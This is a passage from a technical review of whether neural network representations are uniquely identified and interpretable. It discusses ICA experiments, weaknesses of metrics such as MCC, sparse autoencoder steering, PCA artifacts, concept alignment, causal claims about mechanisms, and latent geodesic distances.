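ICA made a large difference on the rendered images and almost none on the photographs. The autoencoder with ICA had a higher average score than the continuous models in the comparison, but QLAE did as well or better on every dataset. Nelson and colleagues report QLAE's scores only in an appendix, which weakens their description of the results as state of the art. They also chose the amount of weight decay using the true variables, so the scores show the method at its best. Locatello and colleagues found that users without those variables have no reliable way to make that choice.

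The last experiment used OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. Biologists want to know whether switching off a gene changes a cell's appearance, but images also vary between laboratory plates for technical reasons. Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish altered cells from 22,062 controls and tested them on plates not used for training. The classifiers combined many decision trees, so the choice of axes matters, as it did for Schulte and colleagues' random forests.

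Averaged over six genes, the AUC was 0.690 for the original representation. Whitening raised it by 0.027, and ICA raised it by another 0.015. Replacing the ICA rotation with a random one lowered the AUC by 0.014 compared with whitening alone, so the gain from ICA came from its particular axes. The combined improvement from whitening and ICA ranged from 0.012 for the gene PLK1 to 0.067 for EIF3H. ICA also concentrated the relevant information in fewer entries: the best quarter had an AUC 39% higher than the rest, compared with 16% in the original representation. The ICA axes are therefore useful, but nobody has measured the true biological variables, so we can't tell whether the axes match them. The results also come from only one trained network, so they don't test agreement between runs.

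### What the standard scores measure

Most of the evidence that networks recover the true variables comes from three scores, described below. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning and found that 25 used the first score, nine the second and two the third.

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each true variable with a different latent entry so that the average absolute correlation is as high as possible, and reports that average.
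- Linear R², the share of variance that a linear map explains, equals 1 for any invertible linear mixture of the true variables.
- DCI disentanglement trains a predictor for each true variable and records how much it relies on each latent entry. An entry scores 1 if only one variable relies on it and 0 if all rely on it equally. The final score is an average weighted by importance.

R² and MCC suit different claims. A representation that matches the true variables up to rotation should have a high R² and a low MCC, so a low MCC doesn't contradict a theorem about linear identifiability.

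Correlated variables make MCC unreliable. Suppose there are three true variables with variance 1. The representation recovers z₁ exactly, and z₂ and z₃ have correlation ρ with each other but not with z₁. One network, which mixes the other two, has the entries z₂ + ½z₃ and ½z₂ + z₃. Another merges them, so that both entries equal z₂ + z₃. From the formulas that Joshi and colleagues derive, the MCC of the mixing network is

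⅓(1 + 2(1 + ½ρ)/√(1.25 + ρ)),

and that of the merging network is

⅓(1 + 2√((1 + ρ)/2)).

| Correlation ρ | MCC, mixing | R², mixing | MCC, merging | R², merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.930 | 1 | 0.805 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.963 | 1 | 0.911 | 0.833 |
| 0.9 | 0.993 | 1 | 0.983 | 0.967 |

The networks are the same in every row, yet their MCC approaches 1 as the variables become more correlated. The merging network scores 0.983 even though it can't distinguish a high z₂ from a high z₃. R² is correctly 1 for the mixing network throughout, but it is also too high for the merging network, because z₂ + z₃ predicts both variables well when they rarely differ.

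When Zhou and Klindt gave their latent variables a correlation of 0.5, the average correlation between variables and matched units was 0.968. This is weak evidence that each unit encoded a single variable, because a representation that mixes the variables can score almost as high.

Mismatched dimensions cause errors in both directions:

| Representation | Score | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers one of ten independent variables and drops the rest | MCC of 1 | False positive |
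| Mixes all variables linearly, with ten entries per variable | DCI disentanglement of about 0.80, up from 0.42 with 1.5 entries per variable | False positive |
| Spreads each variable over ten entries, without mixing variables | MCC of about 0.65 | False negative |
| Drops a variable that two others jointly determine | R² below 1 | False negative |

MCC does not count dropped variables because it averages only over matched pairs. The last row covers cases such as voltage, which equals current times resistance. A representation of current and resistance loses no information by omitting voltage, but the predictors that Joshi and colleagues trained failed to reconstruct voltage from the other two.

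Finally, MCC can be high for pure noise. With n test inputs, a random latent entry has a sample correlation of around 1/√n with any variable, and MCC uses the best of m entries. Joshi and colleagues calculate a resulting score of roughly √(2 log m/n). In their simulations, noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many entries as inputs, and they warn against using MCC when m/n exceeds 0.1. But their formula depends on the logarithm of m, so m/n alone doesn't determine the score. With 4,096 entries and 400 inputs, m/n is above 10 and the formula gives only about 0.2. Scores like 0.83 for noise require very few inputs. They also recommend reporting the score of a random representation of the same size, which avoids the problem whichever rule is right.

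These problems do not affect some of the results from earlier sections. All three scores are reliable when the true variables are independent and equal in number to the latent entries. R² is the right measure for the classification and nonlinear CCA experiments, because their theorems guarantee recovery only up to a linear or affine map. The scores for Nelson and colleagues' autoencoders are harder to interpret, because those autoencoders had twice as many latent entries as true variables.

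### Isolating known concepts in language models

Language models have no agreed list of true variables, so Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, used a grammar to generate sentences with known ones. They generated 382,459 training and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. By repeating some sentences, they could control how strongly two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, were correlated. They ran the sentences through the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and looked for the concepts with several types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) and with linear probes trained on the labels.

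Probes had clearly higher MCC scores than SAEs until the correlation between concepts reached about 0.9. The SAEs did well on most other measures. The concepts were easy to predict from the SAE features, and most features were informative about only one concept. However, each concept was spread over several features, and predicting a concept as well as possible usually took about ten of them.

Mueller and colleagues then tested whether changing a feature changes only its concept. They took the feature most correlated with each concept value, set it to five times its maximum activation, and measured the change in every concept using probes on the model's final layer. Selectivity is the size of the intended change divided by the sum of the changes to other concepts. The table shows averages over concepts with a correlation of 0.1 in the training data.

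| Type of SAE | Selectivity, Pythia-70M | Selectivity, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Trained on differences between pairs of sentences | 0.29 | 0.37 |

All the averages are below 1, so the side effects together typically exceeded the intended effect. But the denominator is a sum of many effects. For positive sentiment, it covers eight values of the other three concepts, so a selectivity of 0.25 means that the intended change was twice the average side effect, and 0.84 means that it was nearly seven times the average side effect. The best features did considerably better than the averages.

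Each feature affected several concepts by itself. When Mueller and colleagues changed two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate changes, with an R² of at least 0.98, so interactions between features don't explain the side effects.

Part of the problem may be the choice of features, because the features that best detect a concept in the input aren't necessarily those that control it in the output. Five times the maximum activation is also far outside the normal range. The models may therefore still represent these concepts separately, but the experiment does show that high scores on correlational measures are poor evidence that someone can change one concept without changing others.

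### The missing test of bias terms

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a parameter restriction. To do that, researchers would train the same model from many seeds with and without the restriction, then measure agreement between runs, the match to the predicted decomposition, and the loss of accuracy. Researchers have done parts of this for other restrictions. Kunin and colleagues compared weight penalties in linear autoencoders, as did Bao and colleagues, and Gerasimov and colleagues measured the stability of different sparsity rules. No published study appears to measure agreement between runs with and without bias terms.

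None of the closest studies compares agreement between runs with and without biases. *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics* (2025) left the bias out of one layer and repeated the experiments with it included. The overall pattern of results hardly changed, but the comparison covers only accuracy and its spread between runs. *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (2022) removed all biases from image classifiers and found almost identical training dynamics, which suggests that biases can be removed with little loss of accuracy on images. It also proves that such a classifier's prediction doesn't depend on image contrast, which follows from the scaling property of bias-free ReLU networks. Nelson and colleagues measured agreement between runs of their MNIST autoencoders, but none of the autoencoders had biases.

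The theory makes different predictions for different models:

| Model | Expected effect on agreement | Decomposition to look for without biases | Where accuracy should suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear autoencoder | The shift disappears, but any linear map remains free | SVD of the uncentred data table instead of PCA | Data with a mean far from zero |
| Softmax classifier | The shift disappears, but any linear map remains free | Log odds that include the label frequencies | Unequal label frequencies with few latent entries |
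| ReLU network with one hidden layer and several inputs | Little change, since almost all such networks are already identifiable | None | Functions that don't scale with the input |

An experimenter could easily miss the first two effects, because CCA and centred kernel alignment subtract the mean from each representation before comparing them, which removes the shift that biases allow. A suitable test would fit one map with a constant and one without, and score both on inputs not used for fitting. For networks without biases, the constant should no longer improve the score. If it doesn't, and the remaining linear mismatch is as large as it was with biases, removing biases has had only the effect that the algebra guarantees. If the linear mismatch also shrinks, training without biases must favour some solutions in a way that the theorems don't cover.

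The linear autoencoder is a good place to start because both decompositions are known in advance. A procedure that can't distinguish them on data with a large mean would be of little use on deeper networks.

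## Whether an identified representation is an interpretable one

When every training run returns the same representation, researchers can agree on a network's internal values and still not know what they mean. Critics argue that a unique representation can fail to explain anything for several reasons. The decomposition may introduce artificial patterns or emphasize the wrong features. The restriction that makes the representation unique may be an arbitrary convention. People may have no words for the variables the decomposition finds, and the network may not use those variables.

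### Patterns that come from the method

PCA finds directions of high variance, whether or not they are meaningful. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, warn that the result may not match the most intuitive explanation of the data. They are commenting on Shinn's work on "phantom oscillations", wave-shaped principal components in data that contain no waves.

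Principal components can be wave-shaped even when no observation looks like a wave. This happens, for example, with twelve sensors arranged in a ring. In each observation, three neighbouring sensors read 1 and the others read 0, and the active group is equally likely to be anywhere on the ring. The covariance between two sensors then depends only on the distance between them, and every matrix of this kind has sines and cosines as eigenvectors. The first two principal components are a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle around the ring, and they explain 55% of the variance. The next two complete two cycles and bring the total to 85%.

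Repeating the analysis on new observations wouldn't expose the problem, because it would give the same waves. Only their starting points could change, since the sine and cosine in each pair have equal variance.

Small differences in timing also produce misleading components. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all follow the same bell-shaped signal z(t) with different strengths aᵢ. If they respond at exactly the same time, there is only one component. But researchers often pool neurons from separate recording sessions, where the response of neuron i may be shifted by a small time τᵢ:

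aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t).

The second term adds a component shaped like the derivative of the signal. For a Gaussian bell and shifts with a standard deviation of a fifth of its width, this component has roughly 2% of the first one's variance. According to the paper, something similar may have happened in a real memory experiment, where the second and third components for the animal's decision looked like the first and second derivatives of the leading one.

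The reply is that researchers can work out such patterns in advance when a decomposition is well understood. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, studies physical systems that look the same from every point of a regular lattice. The lattice determines which waves appear as components, while the variances depend on the configurations of the particular system. The same is true of the ring, where the waves stay the same if five neighbouring sensors are active instead of three, but the first two explain 80% of the variance. Researchers can therefore learn something about the size of the active group from the variances, but only the symmetry of the ring from the components.

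To test whether a component is evidence of some process, a researcher can simulate data with the same smoothness and timing errors but without that process. If the component still appears, it isn't evidence of that process. Recording all the neurons at once would remove the differences between sessions.

### Variance and importance

The components with the most variance do not always matter most to a network, although researchers often study them first on that assumption. *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that show this. The networks received 32 binary inputs and had two outputs, one for an easy yes-or-no task and one for a hard one. The easy task was to detect whether one particular input was on. The hard task was to detect whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The hidden layers had around 256 units, more than enough for both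 tasks, and both outputs were always correct on new data.

A linear head reads both answers from the last hidden layer, so the two features play the same role there. But the easy feature explained over 50% of that layer's variance and the hard feature only about 5%. The leading principal components separated the inputs by the easy answer and showed no clear sign of the hard one. Even the units that contained information about the hard feature usually responded more to the easy one.

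This imbalance distorts comparisons between networks. Representational similarity analysis checks whether two networks place the same pairs of inputs close together. By this measure, a network trained on both questions looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question and very different from one trained only on the hard question. In another comparison, networks trained on the same hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs.

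One cause is that networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard question first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports the original experiments and found similar biases towards or away from features depending on how common they were in the data and where they came in an output sequence.

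The other cause is that a nonlinear feature can have several incompatible representations. Take the simplest version of the hard question, whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Two ReLU units can answer it in either of these ways:

σ(x₁ − x₂) + σ(x₂ − x₁) or σ(x₁ + x₂) − 2σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

| Input | Correct output | Units in the first network | Units in the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
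| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |

The first network gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same representation, and the second does the same for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no function can convert either representation into the other. This is consistent with the uniqueness theorems for ReLU networks because the two functions differ at other inputs, such as (½, ½), where the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. Binary data never include that point. A wide network can use several such solutions at once, which spreads the hard feature over more directions. The gap shrank when the researchers' regression allowed for every combination of the four relevant inputs.

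Lampinen and colleagues accept that the easy feature affects the network's behaviour, so an analysis of the leading components is incomplete but not wrong. Identifiability doesn't require ranking features by variance, and rescaling a ReLU unit changes its variance without changing any prediction. Whitening removes the ranking, but it would also enlarge all the irrelevant directions in the hidden layer, since the two answers need only two.

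The best evidence would be a complete list of what the network does, with a test of which features each behaviour depends on. If these networks could still answer the hard question with the easy feature removed, an analysis that had found only the easy feature would clearly be incomplete. Lampinen and colleagues point out that interventions alone are not enough, because researchers usually intervene on features that PCA or regression has already found. A strong intervention on one feature can also hide the contribution of another. Nobody has a complete list of behaviours for a brain or a large language model.

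### Homomorphic encryption

Lampinen and colleagues also give an extreme example from cryptography. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. In a toy version, we encrypt a whole number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33. The numbers 2 and 4 become 8 and 31. Their product, 248, leaves a remainder of 17, which is the encrypted form of 8. The computer has correctly multiplied 2 by 4, but the values 8, 31 and 17 don't even preserve the order of 2, 4 and 8.

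The toy version can only multiply, whereas full homomorphic encryption can carry out any algebraic computation. Anyone who can decrypt an intermediate result can understand it, but no simple decoder can read it. The toy code is also unique once we fix the encryption method, so a representation can be unique and systematic but still unreadable.

This example shows what is possible, and Lampinen and colleagues don't suggest that trained networks encrypt their representations. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and they think similar constraints may push brains and networks towards simpler formats. To show that the worry applies in practice, someone would have to find a trained network that reliably computes with a variable that simple decoders can't detect.

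### Conventions and real restrictions

A restriction may make a network's representation unique without revealing anything about the data. Fixing a few word vectors in advance, for example, makes all the others unique without affecting how well the model can fit the text. Similarly, longitude is unique because everyone agrees to measure it from Greenwich, but that choice reveals nothing about the Earth. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe latent variables as convenient coordinates and compare them to Cartesian and polar descriptions of the same geometry.

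A restriction is merely a convention if the restricted model can still produce every function or distribution that it could before, because then no data could count against the restriction. Otherwise, the restriction is an assumption that data could show to be wrong.

Removing a bias may or may not limit the functions a network can represent. In a linear autoencoder with a decoder bias, removing the encoder's bias is only a convention, but removing the decoder's bias as well rules out some reconstructions. Removing all biases from a ReLU network rules out every function that doesn't scale with the input.

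The networks that detect whether exactly one input is on are a less obvious case. The second solution needs a bias of −1. Without biases, two ReLU units can still solve the task on the four binary inputs, but only by representing them as the first solution does, up to order and scale. If one unit had a negative output weight, the other would have to respond to both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its response to (1, 1) would be the sum of those two responses. The unit with the negative output weight responds to (1, 1) with at most the sum of its responses to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the output at (1, 1) would be at least 2 instead of 0. Both output weights must therefore be positive, and both units must be off at (1, 1). A unit that responds to (1, 0) then has a negative weight on the other input, so each unit detects one input without the other.

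Removing the biases here determines which inputs have the same internal representation, so it is more than a choice of coordinates. The four inputs don't favour either solution, because both fit them perfectly. Only further inputs, such as (½, ½), could favour one. More generally, a researcher can test a restriction by comparing the restricted and unrestricted models on new data. If the restricted model fits worse, the restriction is wrong, but it may still be wrong if the two fit equally well.

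A convention does no harm if researchers report only what doesn't depend on it. For example, the difference in longitude between two cities is the same whichever meridian is set as zero.

### The human vocabulary

A representation may recover the variables that generated the data and still mean nothing to the person who reads it. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) therefore includes that person in its model. Generative factors G produce an image, the network turns it into a representation M, and a person describes it using their own concepts H. The factors and concepts can be very different. Biological processes make an apple look ripe, but most people would say that it is red. Concepts also differ between people. For example, a doctor may need terms that a patient wouldn't understand.

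Marconato and colleagues treat interpretation as a task of transferring names. Imagine someone with a knob for each factor they understand and a display of the network's representation. They turn the "size" knob, see which entry changes, and call that entry "size". The representation is aligned with the factors if two conditions hold:

- Each entry depends on only one of the factors, so that it doesn't change when the others do.
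- On average, the entry either always rises or always falls as its factor increases.

They prove that the first condition is equivalent to a standard definition of disentanglement, so disentanglement alone does not guarantee alignment. Suppose an entry equals the temperature up to 50 degrees, and 150 minus the temperature above that. It depends only on temperature and gives almost every temperature its own value. But when the temperature passes 50, the entry jumps to nearly 100 and then falls, so someone who reads it as a thermometer would be badly misled.

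A theorem that identifies a representation up to the order and scale of its entries guarantees both conditions with respect to the generative factors, while one that identifies it only up to a linear map does not guarantee the first. The conditions can be stricter than necessary. Marconato and colleagues relax them for groups of related concepts, such as the two coordinates of a position, which a network may mix without making the representation harder to understand.

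Training on labelled concepts doesn't guarantee alignment, because an entry may pick up information unrelated to the concept it is named after. Marconato and colleagues describe a network trained to recognise the shape and size of objects in the centre of an image. When the objects appear near the corners instead, a predictor can use the "shape" and "size" entries to infer where they are. This is called concept leakage, and Marconato and colleagues measure it as the increase in a predictor's average log-likelihood when it uses these entries. Suppose the task is to tell two equally common corners apart, and a predictor using the entries is 75% accurate and always 75% confident. The leakage is then 0.13, compared with a maximum of 0.69 if the predictor could identify the corner with certainty.

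They prove that leakage is zero if the entries contain no information about the excluded factors. Their argument for the converse uses the data-processing inequality in the wrong direction. For example, the entries could reveal position along one diagonal of the image while the task depends only on the other diagonal. Leakage would be zero even though the entries contain information about position. Showing that an entry is free of unwanted information takes more than one task.

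Finding out whether people can use a representation requires experiments with people. Participants could look at some examples, name the entries, and then predict how the entries respond to new examples. Other participants could repeat the test on retrained networks. Uniqueness would help because names chosen for one network would remain valid for the retrained ones.

### Claims about mechanism

A named entry may have no effect on what the network does, as with the information that Sevetlidis appended. Joshi and colleagues argue that claims about a network's mechanisms are causal claims, so they need matching evidence. They use Pearl's causal ladder, which separates three kinds of question, and illustrate it with a language model that refuses harmful requests.

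| Kind of question | Example | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | We can read refusal from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | A change here affects refusal under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | Would a change have made the model refuse this particular prompt? | The change would have worked in this case |

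Suppose a model refuses whenever component A or component B is active. Switching on A makes the model refuse, so A is sufficient. But if B is active, switching off A doesn't stop the refusal, so A isn't necessary. A researcher who only switched A on might wrongly conclude that A is the only refusal mechanism.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims very difficult to verify. This seems too pessimistic for a deterministic network, since we can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and see what happens. The hard part, as they also note, is deciding what else to hold fixed, because changing one activation affects everything computed from it.

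They examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This result depends on how they interpreted ordinary verbs. For example, they counted "encodes" as a possible counterfactual claim, although many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can read the information.

In their view, identifiability matters because an intervention needs a well-defined target. Increasing the first entry of the representation might change only brightness in one network, but both brightness and size in an equivalent network whose representation is rotated. The two experiments would give different results for what "the first entry" does, even though each result would be correct for its own network.

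How precisely a representation must be determined depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that binary classification needs it determined only up to an affine map, that steering a model's behaviour needs only the right group of entries identified, and that editing a particular piece of knowledge needs individual entries identified. They offer this as a starting point and leave open which of these guarantees are enough in practice.

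They also reinterpret the "true variables" in identifiability theorems as reference points for stating which distinctions the available data and experiments can reveal. The theorems don't settle whether these variables exist as separate things in the world. Two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can separate them, so a theorem should guarantee only that their combination can be identified.

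This reading makes the theorems easier to apply to language models, which have no agreed list of true variables. It also weakens their guarantees, because a new kind of experiment could reveal a distinction that earlier ones missed. A claim about a mechanism is therefore most convincing if researchers can find the same target in several trained networks, change it, and get the same specific effect on new inputs. They should also test whether other components could produce that effect.

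### Why uniqueness still matters

Uniqueness still matters despite these objections. Suppose a biologist trains a network on cell images and finds that the third entry of its representation tracks the age of a cell. A colleague repeats the training with another random seed, and the third entry mixes age with size. If both networks fit the data equally well, the biologist has no reason from the data to prefer the first description. The biologist has explained only one training run and needs further evidence to say anything about cells.

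A company that wants to debug one particular model doesn't need to know what another training run would have learned, because the model's weights are fixed. But the explanation it gets can still depend on the random seed of the analysis method. Paulo and Belrose's sparse autoencoders, trained with different seeds, learned different features from the same language model.

Some researchers doubt that uniqueness is necessary. Joshi and colleagues discuss a proposal by Nanda and others to judge interpretability methods by how well they perform on carefully chosen practical tasks. For example, concepts extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters improve, and adding a suitable vector to a language model's activations can make it refuse requests. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task justifies wider conclusions only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test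 but fail elsewhere. They cite probes on sparse autoencoder features that stopped working when the data changed.

This reply is convincing for claims about what a network has learned, but less convincing for claims about usefulness. Engineers can test a method directly under many conditions, and an identifiability theorem also depends on assumptions that may fail when the data change. A fair comparison would use the theory to predict which features will survive a change in the data, and then test those predictions. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework still needs this kind of test.

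Only the property that a researcher reports has to be unique, and that property may be much less than the whole representation. For example, if two principal components have equal variance, it is enough to report the plane they span.

### Distances instead of coordinates

In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to nonlinear generative models. They accept that the latent coordinates are arbitrary and look for relationships between data points that are the same in every equivalent model. In their experience, scientists rarely attach meaning to individual coordinates and more often want to know which cells or proteins are similar.

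The decoder f turns each latent vector into a data point, apart from noise, so its outputs form a curved surface in the space of the data. Syrota and colleagues measure the distance between two latent vectors along this surface, as we measure the distance between two cities along the ground. The shortest such path is called a geodesic. If J is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives, a small latent step dz has the length

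√(dzᵀG dz), with G = JᵀJ.

Suppose two models, a and b, give the same data distribution, and let A be the map that takes each latent vector in the first to the vector in the second with the same decoded output. Then f_b(A(z)) = f_a(z). By the chain rule, J_bJ_A = J_a, and therefore

J_AᵀG_bJ_A = G_a.

Every small step has the same length in both models, so every path does too. Angles, areas and volumes on the surface are also the same, because they depend only on G.

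For example, suppose the data lie on a half circle of radius 1. One model decodes a latent variable z between 0 and 1 to (cos πz, sin πz). Another uses z′ = (z + z²)/2, with the decoder and latent distribution adjusted to give the same data.

| | From the start to the middle of the half circle | From the middle to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Latent distance, first model | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Latent distance, second model | 0.375 | 0.625 |
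| Distance along the half circle, both models | 1.57 | 1.57 |

The theorem requires a closed and bounded latent space and smooth decoders that all cover the same surface. A decoder must not give two latent vectors the same output, and every small latent step must change the output. It must also be possible to recover the distribution of the noise-free outputs from the noisy ones. Ordinary VAEs don't guarantee that different latent vectors have different outputs, but normalizing flows and diffusion models do. The method needs no labels and works on models that have already been trained.

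Syrota and colleagues also claim that straight-line distances between latent vectors can be unique only if the surface is flat, meaning that we could unroll it onto a plane without stretching it, as we can with a cylinder but not a sphere. Requiring a flat surface would limit the data that the model can describe. However, their proof assumes that the latent distance must equal the distance along the surface, and without that assumption the claim is too strong. Han and colleagues' theorem for nonlinear CCA determines the latent vectors up to a rotation, which makes the straight-line distances between them unique even when the data lie on a curved surface.

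To test their method, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different seeds on each of two datasets. For 100 pairs of test images, they measured how much the distance between each pair varied across the models, relative to its average. The first dataset contained three kinds of MNIST digits, and its models had two latent entries and met all the conditions. The second contained photographs of faces (CelebA), and its models, VAEs with 64 latent entries, might give different latent vectors the same output. On both datasets, distances along the surface varied less than straight-line distances.

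The t-statistics for this difference were −8.64 for the digits and −22.33 for the faces. The paper reports p-values of 1.00 because its null hypothesis was that distances along the surface vary less. With the hypotheses reversed, both differences would be highly significant. The test probably overstates the certainty, since all 100 pairs come from the same 30 models. Part of the improvement could come from differences in overall scale between the models' latent spaces, which affect straight-line distances but not distances along the surface.

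Distances along the surface still depend on how we measure distance between data points. Changing one column of a table from metres to millimetres changes these distances, just as it changes the principal components. Syrota and colleagues argue that this choice is easier to justify than a choice of latent coordinates, because most data come with units. Units help less with images, where moving a thin line slightly can change many pixels while a viewer barely notices. The distances are also slow to compute, because each one requires a separate search for the shortest path.

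The method doesn't label individual variables or show which of them are independent, so it is of limited use for causal questions. Researchers can check whether the distances are meaningful when they have an independent measure of similarity. For proteins, they can use shared evolutionary history. Syrota and colleagues cite earlier work by Detlefsen and others in which this kind of latent geometry recovered evolutionary structure that straight-line distances did not capture.
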